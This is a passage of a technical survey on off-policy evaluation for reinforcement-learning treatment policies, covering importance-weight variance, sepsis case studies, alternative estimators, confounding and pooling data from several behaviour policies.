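| 90% | 0.28 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.04 |

With 90% baseline, the test is easy, but the two policies are nearly the same. With 30%, they are clearly different, but about two thirds of the recorded trajectories have a weight below 0.001, although the average weight is 1. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this is typical. Under mild conditions, the weight of almost every trajectory shrinks exponentially with its length, at a rate equal to the KL divergence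 from the behaviour policy to the target. Rare, enormous weights keep the average at 1, and the variance of the plain estimate grows at least exponentially.

Longer treatments therefore need a smaller share of the candidate policy in the mixture. Keeping the second moment at 10 allows a share of about 25% for ten decisions but only 8% for a hundred.

Mixing also shrinks any improvement the candidate offers. If the gain over the baseline is roughly proportional to the candidate's share, raising the baseline's share from 70% to 90% divides the gain by 3 and the standard deviation of the weights by about 6.5, so the gain becomes easier to detect. Beyond 90%, the two shrink by nearly the same factor, so more mixing makes the policy safer to run but its gain no easier to confirm.

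The mixing has to happen at every decision. If the policy is instead chosen at random once per patient, with a 90% chance of the baseline, the second moment is still about 98,000, because a tenth of the patients get the unmixed candidate for all ten decisions.

### What happens in hospital records

The weights can be just as concentrated when the data come from real doctors, who don't choose treatments at random. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested policies that choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. In their main policy, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a *critic*, a separate network that predicts long-term outcomes, selects one. On a test set of 500 patients with about ten decisions each, the ESS was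 1.9 and one patient had two thirds of the total weight, even though Pei and colleagues capped the ratio for each decision at 20.

The problem remained even when a policy stayed close to clinicians' decisions. A small network trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size (ESS) of 2.46. Its importance weights were calculated against a second network of the same design, which stood in for the clinicians. The two networks started from different random values, and the imitating network's probabilities were slightly sharpened. Pei and colleagues conclude that small differences at each decision compound over a patient's stay. They also cite a 2024 study with an ESS of 3.33 from 2,531 intensive-care admissions.

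For a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues mixed every candidate policy with a model of the local doctors' decisions. They gave the candidate the largest share that kept the ESS at or above 10% of the number of patients in a validation set and gave no patient more than 10% of the total weight. They also reduced the 25 actions to five levels of vasopressor. They report the ESS for three control policies, and it never fell below 97 in groups of about 190 patients.

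At this hospital, mixing made the test possible but also removed most of the difference between the policies and the doctors, so their estimated scores were no longer distinguishable. On a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival), the estimated differences ranged from −0.007 to +0.058, and every 95% interval included zero. Even the policy that chose vasopressor levels at random scored 0.330 after mixing, the same as the doctors.

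### Estimators with less variance

Other remedies leave the candidate alone and change the estimator. Each gets its extra precision from an assumption about the problem.

**Per-decision weights.** The per-decision estimator weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, because later decisions can't affect it. In the five-treatment example, the second moment of the weight is 5 for the first reward and reaches 9.8 million only for the tenth. This helps if rewards arrive early or if later rewards count for little. In this example, the growth stops only if the discount factor is below about 0.45, which means a reward two decisions away counts for only about a fifth as much. Per-decision weighting doesn't help if the only reward is survival at the end, as in the sepsis study.

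Per-decision weights can even increase the variance. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the plain estimate has a variance of 0.12 and the per-decision estimate has a variance of 0.245. The individual terms become less noisy, but their errors cancel less.

**Self-normalised weights**, the weights used in weighted importance sampling, keep the estimate within the range of the recorded returns. This prevents absurd values but doesn't supply missing information. When the effective sample size (ESS) is near 1, the estimate is roughly the outcome of one patient. In the five-treatment example with 10,000 trajectories, every weight is usually zero, so there is no estimate.

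**Doubly robust estimators.** These start from a model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat V(s_i)+w_i\bigl(R_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where Q̂(s,a) is the predicted return after action a in state s, and V̂(s) is the average of those predictions over the target policy's actions. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. Its variance depends on the size of the prediction errors. If they are a tenth as large as the returns, the variance falls about a hundredfold, which in the five-treatment example is worth slightly less than three decisions out of ten. The exponential growth remains.

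The sepsis results from the first hospital show how estimates like these behave when the weights are this uneven. The third column uses only the prediction model.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Model alone | ESS of 500 | Ratios capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as modelled | 0.67 (0.64 to 0.69) | 0.57 | 500 | 0% |
| Random treatment | −1.50 (−2.00 to 0.84) | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1% |
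| Imitation network | −0.48 (−0.82 to 0.90) | 0.58 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Language model with critic | 0.88 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.69 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Critic alone | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.06) | 0.68 | 1.1 | 92% |

No policy can have a value below −1, so the estimate for random treatment is impossible. The narrow intervals are more worrying for a safety test, because the policies that have them are those with the most capped ratios, not those with more usable data. The cap also raises low ratios. When the clinicians took an action the target policy would never take, the ratio should be 0, but the cap raises it to 1/20. This happened at most of the critic-alone policy's decisions, because it always picks a single treatment. The intervals also leave out any error in the fitted models, which were held fixed while patients were resampled.

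Pei and colleagues report that their main policy beat the clinicians by 0.214, with an interval of 0.091 to 0.300, and that removing the cap barely changed the estimate. They treat agreement between the doubly robust estimate and the model as better evidence than either alone because the two fail in different ways, but they acknowledge that the doubly robust estimate also uses the model's predictions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating such agreement as a diagnostic that doesn't justify the assumptions the estimators share. Because the ESS is 1.9, the improvement of 0.214 is still a hypothesis to be tested in a trial.

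**Learned models.** The model in the table is *fitted Q evaluation* (FQE). It learns to predict the return from taking each action in each state and then following the target policy. It does this by repeatedly fitting its predictions to the current reward plus its own prediction for the next state. FQE uses no importance weights, so it avoids their variance, but it relies on the model being flexible enough to represent the true values and on its predictions being accurate for treatments that are rare in the data.

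The clinicians' row allows a rough check of the model's estimates. About 15% of the patients died, which gives an average outcome of about 0.70, or about 0.64 after discounting over a typical stay. The model's estimate for the clinicians is 0.57, with an interval of 0.553 to 0.581. This error of about 0.07, for the policy with the most data, is more than half of the 0.12 improvement the model predicts for the new policy. Some of the error may cancel when comparing the two policies, but nobody can verify that from the records.

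Using the values that a learning algorithm assigned to its own policy is worse. In about 450 training runs on the stroke registry, Rhee found that these values gave improvement estimates 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's.

**Weights on state visits.** This estimator gives each recorded step a single ratio as its weight, rather than multiplying ratios along the trajectory. The ratio is the probability that the target policy would be in that state and take that action at that time, divided by the same probability under the policy that collected the data. If treatments in the five-treatment example have no effect on later states, the weight is 5 or 0 at every step. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance grows at most with the square of the number of steps if these ratios are bounded and known exactly. In practice an analyst has to estimate the ratios, which adds error. Even with exact ratios,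 this estimator had a variance of 0.32 in another of their two-step problems, compared with 0.23 for the plain estimator.

This reduction depends on trajectories from different policies passing through the same states. If the state includes the full history of treatment, two policies reach the same state only by taking the same actions, so the weights are again the full product. Medical states often include part of that history. In the sepsis study, the state contained the highest vasopressor dose and the total fluid so far. A state with fewer variables makes the weights smaller but is more likely to omit something that affects the outcome.

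**Factored actions.** A treatment is often a combination, such as a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Rebello, Tang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the contribution of each part separately, with weights for that part only. If the baseline picks uniformly from five levels of each drug and the candidate always picks the same combination, the second moment of the weight over ten decisions is 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, for the combined action and 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, for each drug alone.

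The method is unbiased if the reward is a sum of one part per drug, each drug affects only its own part of the state, and both policies choose the two doses independently. Fluids and vasopressors both act on blood pressure, so the second condition would fail on the ward. When Rebello and colleagues added an interaction between the two parts of the action to a simulated problem, the bias rose quickly as the interaction grew. They tested only small simulated problems. The method also requires the analyst to know how the reward divides between the drugs.

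In simulations by Rebello and colleagues, the variance of plain importance sampling first rose and then fell as episodes grew longer, while its estimates collapsed towards zero. They call this a loss of coverage. The behaviour policy could still have produced every trajectory, but the rare ones with enormous weights no longer appeared in the samples. An analyst who looked only at the variance would wrongly conclude that the estimates had become more reliable.

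### Treatments nobody has tried

A better estimator won't remove the remaining obstacles, and most would also persist with more data of the same kind. One is a lack of coverage, which *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls *deficient support*. The paper shows that it can badly mislead both evaluations and algorithms that learn from logged data. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), full support may be infeasible in real systems with many actions.

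Even a small share of untried actions matters over a long treatment. If a candidate policy has a 5% chance of taking an untried action at each decision, about 40% of its ten-decision trajectories contain at least one. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and nothing else is assumed, the candidate's value can only be narrowed from the log to a range 0.40 wide, even with unlimited data. A mask like SODA-RL's avoids this problem by excluding untried actions, but it also rules out learning about them. To learn about them, someone has to try them in small amounts first, and in some decision problems even planning safe data collection is computationally intractable.

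### Hidden causes of past decisions

Doctors act on things that aren't recorded, such as how a patient looks. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) describes sepsis patients whose undiagnosed heart failure delays their sepsis diagnosis and therefore their antibiotics. Heart failure also makes death more likely, so early antibiotics look more effective than they are.

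One way to deal with this is to assume a limit on the hidden influence and compute the worst case. In the invented ward, 14 of the 20 vasopressor patients recovered, so the estimated recovery rate if everyone got the drug is 0.70. If a hidden sign could double or halve any patient's odds of getting the drug, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.33 instead of the recorded 0.2, and a patient's weight could be anywhere from 9 to 3. In the worst case, the recovered patients have weight 3 and the other six have weight 9, which gives a rate of (14 × 3)/(14 × 3 + 6 × 9) = 0.44, below the floor of 0.54. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the worst case is 0.55 and the policy just passes, ignoring sampling error. Data from more patients would not narrow the range of recovery rates that the hidden sign allows.

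Errors multiply over several decisions. If hidden causes inflate each ratio by 20%, ten decisions inflate the weight by a factor of about 6. Namkoong and colleagues show that even a little confounding at every decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They get useful bounds by assuming that hidden causes affect only one decision, such as the choice of first antibiotics, after which staff follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, these bounds were informative, while a naive bound was far too wide.

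Other researchers make different assumptions. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, allows hidden causes at every step but assumes they are drawn afresh each time, which doesn't fit a lasting condition such as heart failure. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, include hidden causes that are fixed from the start, in problems with no set end. All these bounds depend on an assumed strength of confounding, and the 2025 thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* points out that it may be impossible to verify such assumptions from observational data alone.

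A result can also pass a check for hidden causes and still be biased. Rhee computed an *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The apparent improvement that later vanished had an E-value of 18.4, which made it look very robust. But the bias came from how ill the patients were at admission, which was recorded and had entered through the reward. The pattern recurred with outcomes after one year, where the same correction changed an improvement of 0.0133 to −0.0004.

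When diverse policies are used in a cycle, hidden causes are mainly a problem in the first round, when the data come from human decisions. This assumes that staff follow the software's choices in later rounds.

### Unknown action probabilities

Even without hidden causes, errors multiply when an analyst has to estimate the behaviour policy. If the true probability of each recorded action is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.20, each ratio is 25% too large, and multiplying ten of them gives a weight more than nine times its correct value.

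*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports how large such errors were in a pilot with 23 sessions. The coaching system chose a tool and a style for each reply, and the researchers reconstructed the probabilities of both afterwards. On average, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for styles. If the system uses a tool 30% of the time, an error of 0.157 could lower the predicted probability to about 14% and roughly double the weight. The researchers evaluate each turn as a separate decision and sensibly don't claim to estimate the long-run value, but this leaves out any effect of one reply on the rest of the conversation.

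### A changing environment

All the tests so far assume that patients or customers will keep responding as they did in the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, 2025) studies how to use last month's data to estimate how an online shop's policy will perform next month. The estimator relies on recurring patterns, such as seasons, weekdays and holidays. Shimizu reports that it substantially outperforms existing methods, but it can't predict a change that has no precedent in the log.

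A partial check is to train on earlier records and test on later ones. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) did this for an intensive-care policy whose estimated value was 0.679, compared with 0.528 for the clinicians. Splitting by time lowered the policy's estimate by 0.014, which the paper interprets as mild drift. This is reassuring about change within one database, but it is weak evidence about a new drug or a different hospital. In Pei and colleagues' study, 34% of patients died at the second hospital, compared with 15% at the first. For the second hospital, Pei and colleagues reused the language model but refitted the critic and all the evaluation models on local data.

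Collecting diverse data takes several rounds, so the oldest records may be out of date by the time they are used to test the newest candidate policy. Discarding them reduces the bias but leaves less data for the test.

### Thresholds nobody can justify

The floor is an input to the test, and the result can depend heavily on it. In the invented ward, the t-test needed 415 patients to confirm the new policy against a floor of 0.54. It would need about 185 with a floor of 0.50, and about 1,660 with a floor of 0.58. A hospital could justify any of the three, because it might accept a small loss in exchange for knowledge or require a clear benefit before changing its policy.

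If the floor is set at the baseline's value, a policy can pass with a trivial improvement. The apparent gain in the stroke registry was highly statistically significant but only 6% of the smallest change that counts as clinically important. The right floor depends on what patients and doctors would accept, which the log doesn't record.

### Rare, severe harm

A test of average value can hardly detect harm that happens once in thousands of cases, so the natural alternative is to count harms directly. If a policy's true rate of severe harm is p, the chance that none occurs in n runs is (1−p)ⁿ. When none occurs, setting this chance to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

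Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless runs. If one run is harmful, it takes about 47,000. Testing ten policies separately takes about 300,000 harmless runs, or about 530,000 with a Bonferroni correction. Pooling runs across policies doesn't reduce the number required to confirm that each policy is safe. If ten policies share 30,000 harmless runs equally, their average rate is below 1 in 10,000, but each policy has only 3,000 runs, so any one of them could have a rate of 1 in 1,000.

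These numbers are for direct runs, which expose people to the policy whose safety is in question. Logged data can replace direct runs, but more trajectories are needed. Let W be the largest possible weight, so that no trajectory is more than W times as likely under the candidate as under the behaviour policy. The candidate's rate of harm is then at most W times the behaviour policy's. Confirming the same limit on the candidate's harm therefore means showing that the behaviour policy's rate is W times lower, which takes W times as many harmless trajectories. For the five-treatment candidate with 90% baseline, W is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, so about 870,000 harmless logged trajectories are needed. For the pure candidate, the number is about 290 billion.

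## Pooling data from several behaviour policies

After several candidate behaviour policies have passed their tests and been run, an analyst must combine their trajectories to evaluate the next target policy. With a poor method, extra data can make the estimate worse, and most of the benefit of running different policies can be lost.

### Own-policy, mixture and precision weights

Suppose behaviour policies b₁ to b_K have collected n₁ to n_K trajectories, n in total. The simplest method gives each trajectory an importance weight with the policy that produced it in the denominator, then averages the weighted returns over all n trajectories. With these *own-policy weights*, the estimate is unbiased if every behaviour policy covers the target policy.

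*Mixture weights* divide by the average probability of the recorded actions under all the behaviour policies:

$$\bar w(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\prod_t b_k(a_t|s_t)}.$$

A sequence of actions that b₁ rarely produces then gets a moderate weight if another policy produces it often. This rule is usually called the *balance heuristic*. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) applies it to policies that make a single decision. Only the average of the behaviour policies has to cover the target, so one policy may omit actions that another takes. However, the analyst needs the probability of each recorded action under every behaviour policy, not just the one that was running, so they must keep a working copy of every policy.

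*Precision weights* work at the level of whole datasets. The analyst computes a separate estimate V̂ₖ from each policy's data, using own-policy weights, and averages the K estimates in proportion to their precision:

$$\hat V=\sum_k\alpha_k\hat V_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1/\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_k)}{\sum_j 1/\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_j)}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a case in which the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns 1. The target policy takes the right action 80% of the time, the first behaviour policy 20% and the second 90%. Each behaviour policy supplies one record. The paper gives the variances for own-policy weights and for the second record alone, and the other two follow from the formulas above:

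| Data and weights | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Both records, own-policy weights | 64.27 |
| Both records, mixture weights | 12.43 |
| Second policy's record only | 4.27 |
| Both records, precision weights (variances known) | 4.20 |

With own-policy weights, the first policy's record is so noisy that discarding it improves the estimate. Mixture weights remove most of the noise but still do worse than the second record alone. If the variances are known, precision weights can't do worse than the second record alone, because the first record's weight could be set to zero, although here it is 1.7%.

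Agarwal and colleagues prove that mixture weights never have a higher variance than own-policy weights when every behaviour policy covers the target. The same holds for precision weights with known variances, but neither method is always better than the other. Mixture weights do better when the policies are specialists that favour different actions. In an invented example, the reward is always 1 and there are two actions. One behaviour policy takes the first action 99% of the time, the other takes the second action 99% of the time, and the target takes each half the time. With 50 records from each policy, the average of the behaviour policies is identical to the target, so every mixture weight is 1 and the estimate has no error. With precision weights, the standard error is 0.49, because each policy's data give a poor estimate alone. A search for diverse policies may well produce specialists,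 which is a reason to prefer mixture weights for its data.

### Estimating the precision weights

Lai, Zou and Song (2020), in *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, extended precision weights from single decisions to sequences. They prove that the formula for αₖ gives the lowest variance of any fixed weighting if the separate estimates are unbiased and independent. The variance of the combined estimate is then

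$$\frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_k)}.$$

A finer version gives each policy a different weight at each time step. One policy might resemble the target in the first few steps and another later on, so the best source of data can change during a trajectory. In theory, this version's variance is no higher than that of the version with one weight per policy. However, it requires the covariances between the estimates at different steps, which are harder to estimate than a single variance per policy.

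To test both versions, Lai and colleagues trained 100 policies in a simulated recommender system and collected a million records with each. Every policy served in turn as the target, with between one and five others supplying the data. They used half of the data to estimate the variances and the other half to estimate the value. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, over the 50 targets that they reserved for the final comparison:

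| Estimator and weighting | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, all data treated alike | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| Importance sampling, weight per policy | 1.94 | 1.44 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| Importance sampling, weight per policy and step | 1.91 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Doubly robust, all data treated alike | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
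| Doubly robust, weight per policy | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, weight per policy and step | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

With five behaviour policies, using one weight per policy cut the error of importance sampling by 24% but did not help the doubly robust estimator. The finer weighting cut the doubly robust estimator's error by 18%, but did worse than one weight per policy for importance sampling. Lai and colleagues suggest that errors in the covariances may have outweighed the finer weighting's theoretical advantage. The doubly robust results also include a milder case of harmful data, since adding a fourth policy raised the error from 0.31 to 0.38 when all data were weighted equally.

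The first column suggests that much of the importance-sampling error was not sampling noise. Setting aside half the data should nearly double an error that comes from noise, but it raised this one by only 3%. Lai and colleagues capped the importance weights at 2,000, and the resulting bias may be the larger part of the error. Precision weights minimise variance and don't account for bias. They may still have reduced the bias, because policies with low variance are usually those whose importance weights seldom reach the cap.

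Lai and colleagues left mixture weights out of the experiment because they knew of no sequential version. The formula above extends them to sequences. The probabilities of states and rewards are the same under every behaviour policy, so they cancel from the average as they do from a single ratio.

Precision weights can fail when each policy has few records rather than a million, because the analyst has to estimate the variances, and a small sample can make the least reliable data look the most reliable. In the example of the two specialists, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 records from the first policy contains its rare action. All 50 records then have the same importance weight, 0.505, so their sample variance is zero and they get all the influence. If the analyst estimates the variances from the same records, this happens to at least one of the two policies 84% of the time, and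 the estimate is then 0.505 instead of 1. Using separate data for the variances, as Lai and colleagues did, removes the bias but leaves the choice of precision weights just as erratic.

### The lowest possible variance

Since neither mixture nor precision weights always win, an analyst seems to need to know the answer before choosing a method. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found a way out for single decisions. They considered all estimators that combine importance weights of any kind, including weights that depend on which policy produced the record, with a prediction of the reward. The best one is the doubly robust estimator described earlier, with mixture weights π(a|s)/b̄(a|s), where b̄ is the average of the behaviour policies, weighted by their shares of the data. If its reward predictions q̂ are exact, the variance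 is

$$\frac1n\left(\mathbb{E}_{\bar b}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\bar b(a|s)}\right)^2\sigma^2(s,a)\right]+\mathrm{Var}[v(s)]\right),$$

where σ²(s,a) is the variance of the reward for a given state and action, and v(s) is the target's expected reward in state s. In Agarwal and colleagues' example both terms are zero, because each action has a fixed reward and the target does equally well in every state.

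Kallus and colleagues prove that knowing which policy produced each sample doesn't lower the minimum variance an estimator can achieve. This is surprising because the policy labels provide extra information. Precision weights help only when the reward predictions are poor or missing.

When the predictions are estimated, the estimator's variance approaches the minimum as the data grow, provided that the predictions converge to the truth and are fitted on different records from those they correct. *Cross-fitting* meets the second condition without wasting data. The analyst splits the records into parts, fits the predictions for each part on the other parts, and averages the results. The variance can also approach the minimum when the behaviour policies are unknown, but only if the estimated probabilities and the predictions both improve quickly enough.

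Kallus and colleagues tested this on two datasets of handwritten digits. The action was to name the digit, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the target policy was a trained classifier. The two behaviour policies followed the classifier 95% and 5% of the time and otherwise guessed. They varied the ratio of records from the two policies from 1:10 to 10:1 and repeated each setting 200 times. Which of the older estimators did best depended on the dataset and the ratio, as theory predicts, but the proposed estimators did better overall.

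The labels helped in fitting the predictions. One version of the estimator chooses q̂ to minimise the variance of the final estimate instead of the prediction error. Its error was up to 45% lower when that calculation accounted for how many records each policy had supplied than when it treated the records as draws from a single average policy. On one dataset, though, ordinary predictions did better when most records came from the policy close to the target.

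Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive an estimator that needs no reward predictions. It uses the fact that, for each behaviour policy, the ratio bₖ/b̄ has an expected average of exactly 1 over the pooled data. If the ratio averages 1.1 in a particular sample, the sample contains too many of the actions that bₖ favours, and the estimator can correct for it:

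$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\bar b(a_i|s_i)}\,r_i-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\left(\frac{b_k(a_i|s_i)}{\bar b(a_i|s_i)}-1\right)\right].$$

The coefficients αₖ are no longer shares and may be negative. The analyst finds them by solving K equations whose terms are averages over the data. In Agarwal and colleagues' example they are −0.89 and 9.09, and they bring the variance down to zero, the same as exact reward predictions would. (This ignores the error from estimating the coefficients, which two records could not support.)

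The correction is complete only if the target policy's probabilities, multiplied by the expected rewards, are a weighted sum of the behaviour policies' probabilities. This is unlikely with two behaviour policies and hundreds of actions. Each added behaviour policy gives the estimator another direction in which to correct, unless it is a weighted sum of the others, as a duplicate is. Huh and Seo report that, on benchmark datasets, their estimator generally improved on older importance-sampling methods for several behaviour policies.

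### Two theorems about an equal split

All the methods so far start from existing data. Cohen and colleagues asked in 2018 how to divide the next n trajectories among K behaviour policies that have already passed a safety test. If the target policies were known, an analyst could calculate the best division. But in a cycle of testing and collection, the next candidates depend on data not yet collected. Cohen and colleagues therefore aimed for estimates of roughly equal variance across candidates, to avoid favouring those that resemble a policy used to collect the data.

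Their measure of unevenness is the average gap between each candidate's variance and the mean variance. Let k* be the division of trajectories among the policies that minimises this measure for the unknown candidates. The distance between two divisions is the sum, over policies, of the absolute differences in trajectory counts.

The first theorem shows that an equal split has the smallest worst-case distance from k*. That distance is at most 2n − 2n/K, wherever k* lies. Taking all n trajectories from one policy can give a distance as large as 2n. If that policy is chosen at random, the expected distance is exactly 2n − 2n/K, the same as the equal split's worst case.

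This guarantee weakens as the number of policies grows. For 100 trajectories, the equal split is at most 100 away from k* with two policies and at most 180 away with ten. Using a single policy can be up to 200 away in both cases.

A short distance from k* does not ensure even variances either. Suppose that the reward is always 1, one behaviour policy takes two actions equally often, and another takes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The target policies are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). With own-policy weights, 100 records from the first behaviour policy give a standard error of 0.08 for both targets. Splitting the 100 records equally between the two behaviour policies gives less even standard errors, 0.136 for the first target and 0.059 for the second.

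A more direct argument for the equal split uses Jensen's inequality. With own-policy weights, each candidate's variance is a straight-line function of the trajectory counts, so the unevenness is a convex function of them. The equal split is the average of the K plans that each use only one policy, so its unevenness is at most the average unevenness of those plans, and in the example it equals that average.

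The second theorem is the limit mentioned earlier. Averaged over the candidates, the variance with an equal split equals the expected variance from using one randomly chosen behaviour policy for every trajectory.

Both theorems assume own-policy weights. With mixture weights, the equality in the second theorem becomes an inequality in favour of the equal split, so the average variance stays the same or falls. This follows because Agarwal and colleagues' result applies to each candidate separately.

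### A one-step example

An invented example with one decision and two actions shows how much this changes. The two behaviour policies choose the actions with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the two target policies choose them with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). There are 100 records. The reward is always 1, so both target policies have a value of 1. A target policy passes if its estimated value minus 1.645 standard errors, which is a 95% lower bound under a normal approximation, is at least 0.85.

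| Data and weights | Standard error, target (0.9, 0.1) | Standard error, target (0.1, 0.9) | Typical lower bounds | Targets that typically pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the first policy | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.96 and 0.71 | One |
| 50 from each, own-policy weights | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.79 and 0.79 | None |
| 50 from each, mixture weights | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.89 and 0.89 | Both |
| 50 from each, precision weights (variances known) | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.94 and 0.94 | Both |

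The first two rows agree with both theorems. The equal split makes the standard errors identical, and the average variance is 0.0156 in both rows. At a threshold of 0.85, the even estimates confirm neither target as good, while the uneven ones confirm one. At 0.75, the even estimates would typically confirm both targets and the uneven ones still only one, so whether evenness helps depends on the threshold. Mixture weights cut the average variance to about a quarter of its value, 0.0041, which lets both targets pass at 0.85.

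"Typically" refers to a sample in which the estimate equals the true value. Over repeated samples, treating the standard errors as known, each target passes about a third of the time with own-policy weights and about three quarters of the time with mixture weights. With mixture weights, the two estimates always sum to 2, so when one is higher, the other is lower. At least one target always passes, and both pass about half the time.

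The constant reward isolates the effect of the weights, but it also makes some alternative estimators look better than they usually would. Weighted importance sampling would return exactly 1 every time, as would the doubly robust estimator with correct reward predictions. If the predicted reward were 0.9 for both actions, the doubly robust estimator with mixture weights would have a standard error of only 0.0064.

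Taking exactly 50 records from each behaviour policy also reduces the standard error with mixture weights. It is 0.064, but would be 0.08 if a coin toss chose the policy for each record, because the number of records from each policy would then vary by chance. Kallus and colleagues prove that fixed numbers of records never do worse than random ones for this kind of estimator, and that the advantage disappears when the reward predictions are exact.

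### Mixture weights in a safety test

Cohen and colleagues' safety test assumes that all weighted returns have the same expected value. This is true with own-policy weights under full coverage, but not with mixture weights. For the target (0.9, 0.1), the average mixture weight is 1.48 for records from the first behaviour policy and 0.52 for those from the second, and it is 1 only when the two sets are combined.

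An ordinary t-test on the pooled records treats this gap between policies as noise. This gives a standard error of about 0.08, which makes the test stricter than necessary. Computing the variance separately for each policy's records and then combining the variances gives the correct standard error of 0.064.

The problem is more serious for the betting test described earlier. That test is valid only if, when the policy's value is at or below the floor, each trajectory in turn has an expected weighted return no higher than the floor. A run of records from the first behaviour policy would break this condition and could let a substandard policy pass. Choosing the behaviour policy at random for each trajectory restores the condition but gives the larger standard error.

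Collecting data in repeated rounds causes another difficulty because the policies in later rounds depend on the results of earlier ones. If the mixture includes policies from all rounds, the weights of early trajectories depend on those trajectories' own rewards, and the estimate can be biased. Kallus and colleagues leave the best estimator for such adaptive data to future work. A cautious analyst can use mixture weights within each round, where the policies are fixed before collection starts, and then average the rounds' estimates in proportions chosen in advance.

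### A set of policies or one randomised policy

A single randomised policy could take all the same actions as a diverse set of policies and would be simpler to run. Cohen and colleagues object that such a policy can perform well only if it has little randomness, which limits its exploration. The two approaches also differ statistically, as seen earlier with the five dose policies, and this difference grows with the length of the trajectory.

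For example, two deterministic policies, A and B, might choose different actions at each of ten steps, with A as the target. If half the trajectories follow A throughout and half follow B, the average probability of A's action sequence under the two policies is 1/2, so a trajectory from A has a mixture weight of 2 and one from B has a weight of 0. If a single policy instead chooses between A's action and B's with equal probability at every step, the probability of A's sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, and a trajectory that matches it has a weight of 1,024.

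Among 1,000 trajectories, the first scheme supplies 500 that match the target. The second supplies about one on average, with a 38% chance of supplying none. In general, if a target supplies a share f of the trajectories, the weights cannot exceed 1/f.

The cap depends on using mixture weights correctly. With own-policy weights, trajectories from A have a weight of 1 and those from B count as zero, so the estimate is half the true value. This is a failure of coverage, because B never takes A's actions. Another error is to average the two policies' probabilities at each step before multiplying across steps, rather than after. That gives every trajectory from A a weight of 1,024 and makes the estimate 512 times too large.

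The two schemes also differ in safety. If A and B have both passed a test that their expected return meets a floor, a scheme that follows one or the other for a whole episode meets it too, because its expected return lies between theirs. Tossing a coin at every step creates a new, untested policy. Suppose A gives one drug for ten hours and B gives another. With hourly coin tosses, 99.8% of patients would get both drugs, a combination that neither test covered.

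As with the doses, the randomised policy works better for targets that combine A and B. If a target follows A for five steps and then B, trajectories that follow one policy throughout never contain its action sequence, so the average of the two policies doesn't cover it. The randomised policy produces that sequence once in 1,024 trajectories. A compromise is to choose between A and B at random at the start and again after the fifth step. Each of the four possible sequences then has a weight of 4, but the two mixed sequences need their own safety test.

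Sometimes the right estimator can evaluate a combination of policies that is missing from the data. Kallus and colleagues outline, without a formal proof, a version of the state-visit weights described earlier that averages the visits over all the behaviour policies. If A and B reach the same state after five steps, the estimator can use data from A's first half and B's second half to evaluate the combined target. But if their treatments have left patients in different conditions by then, the data contain no evidence about how B would affect patients whom A has treated.

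## The Diverse Exploration algorithm and its experiments

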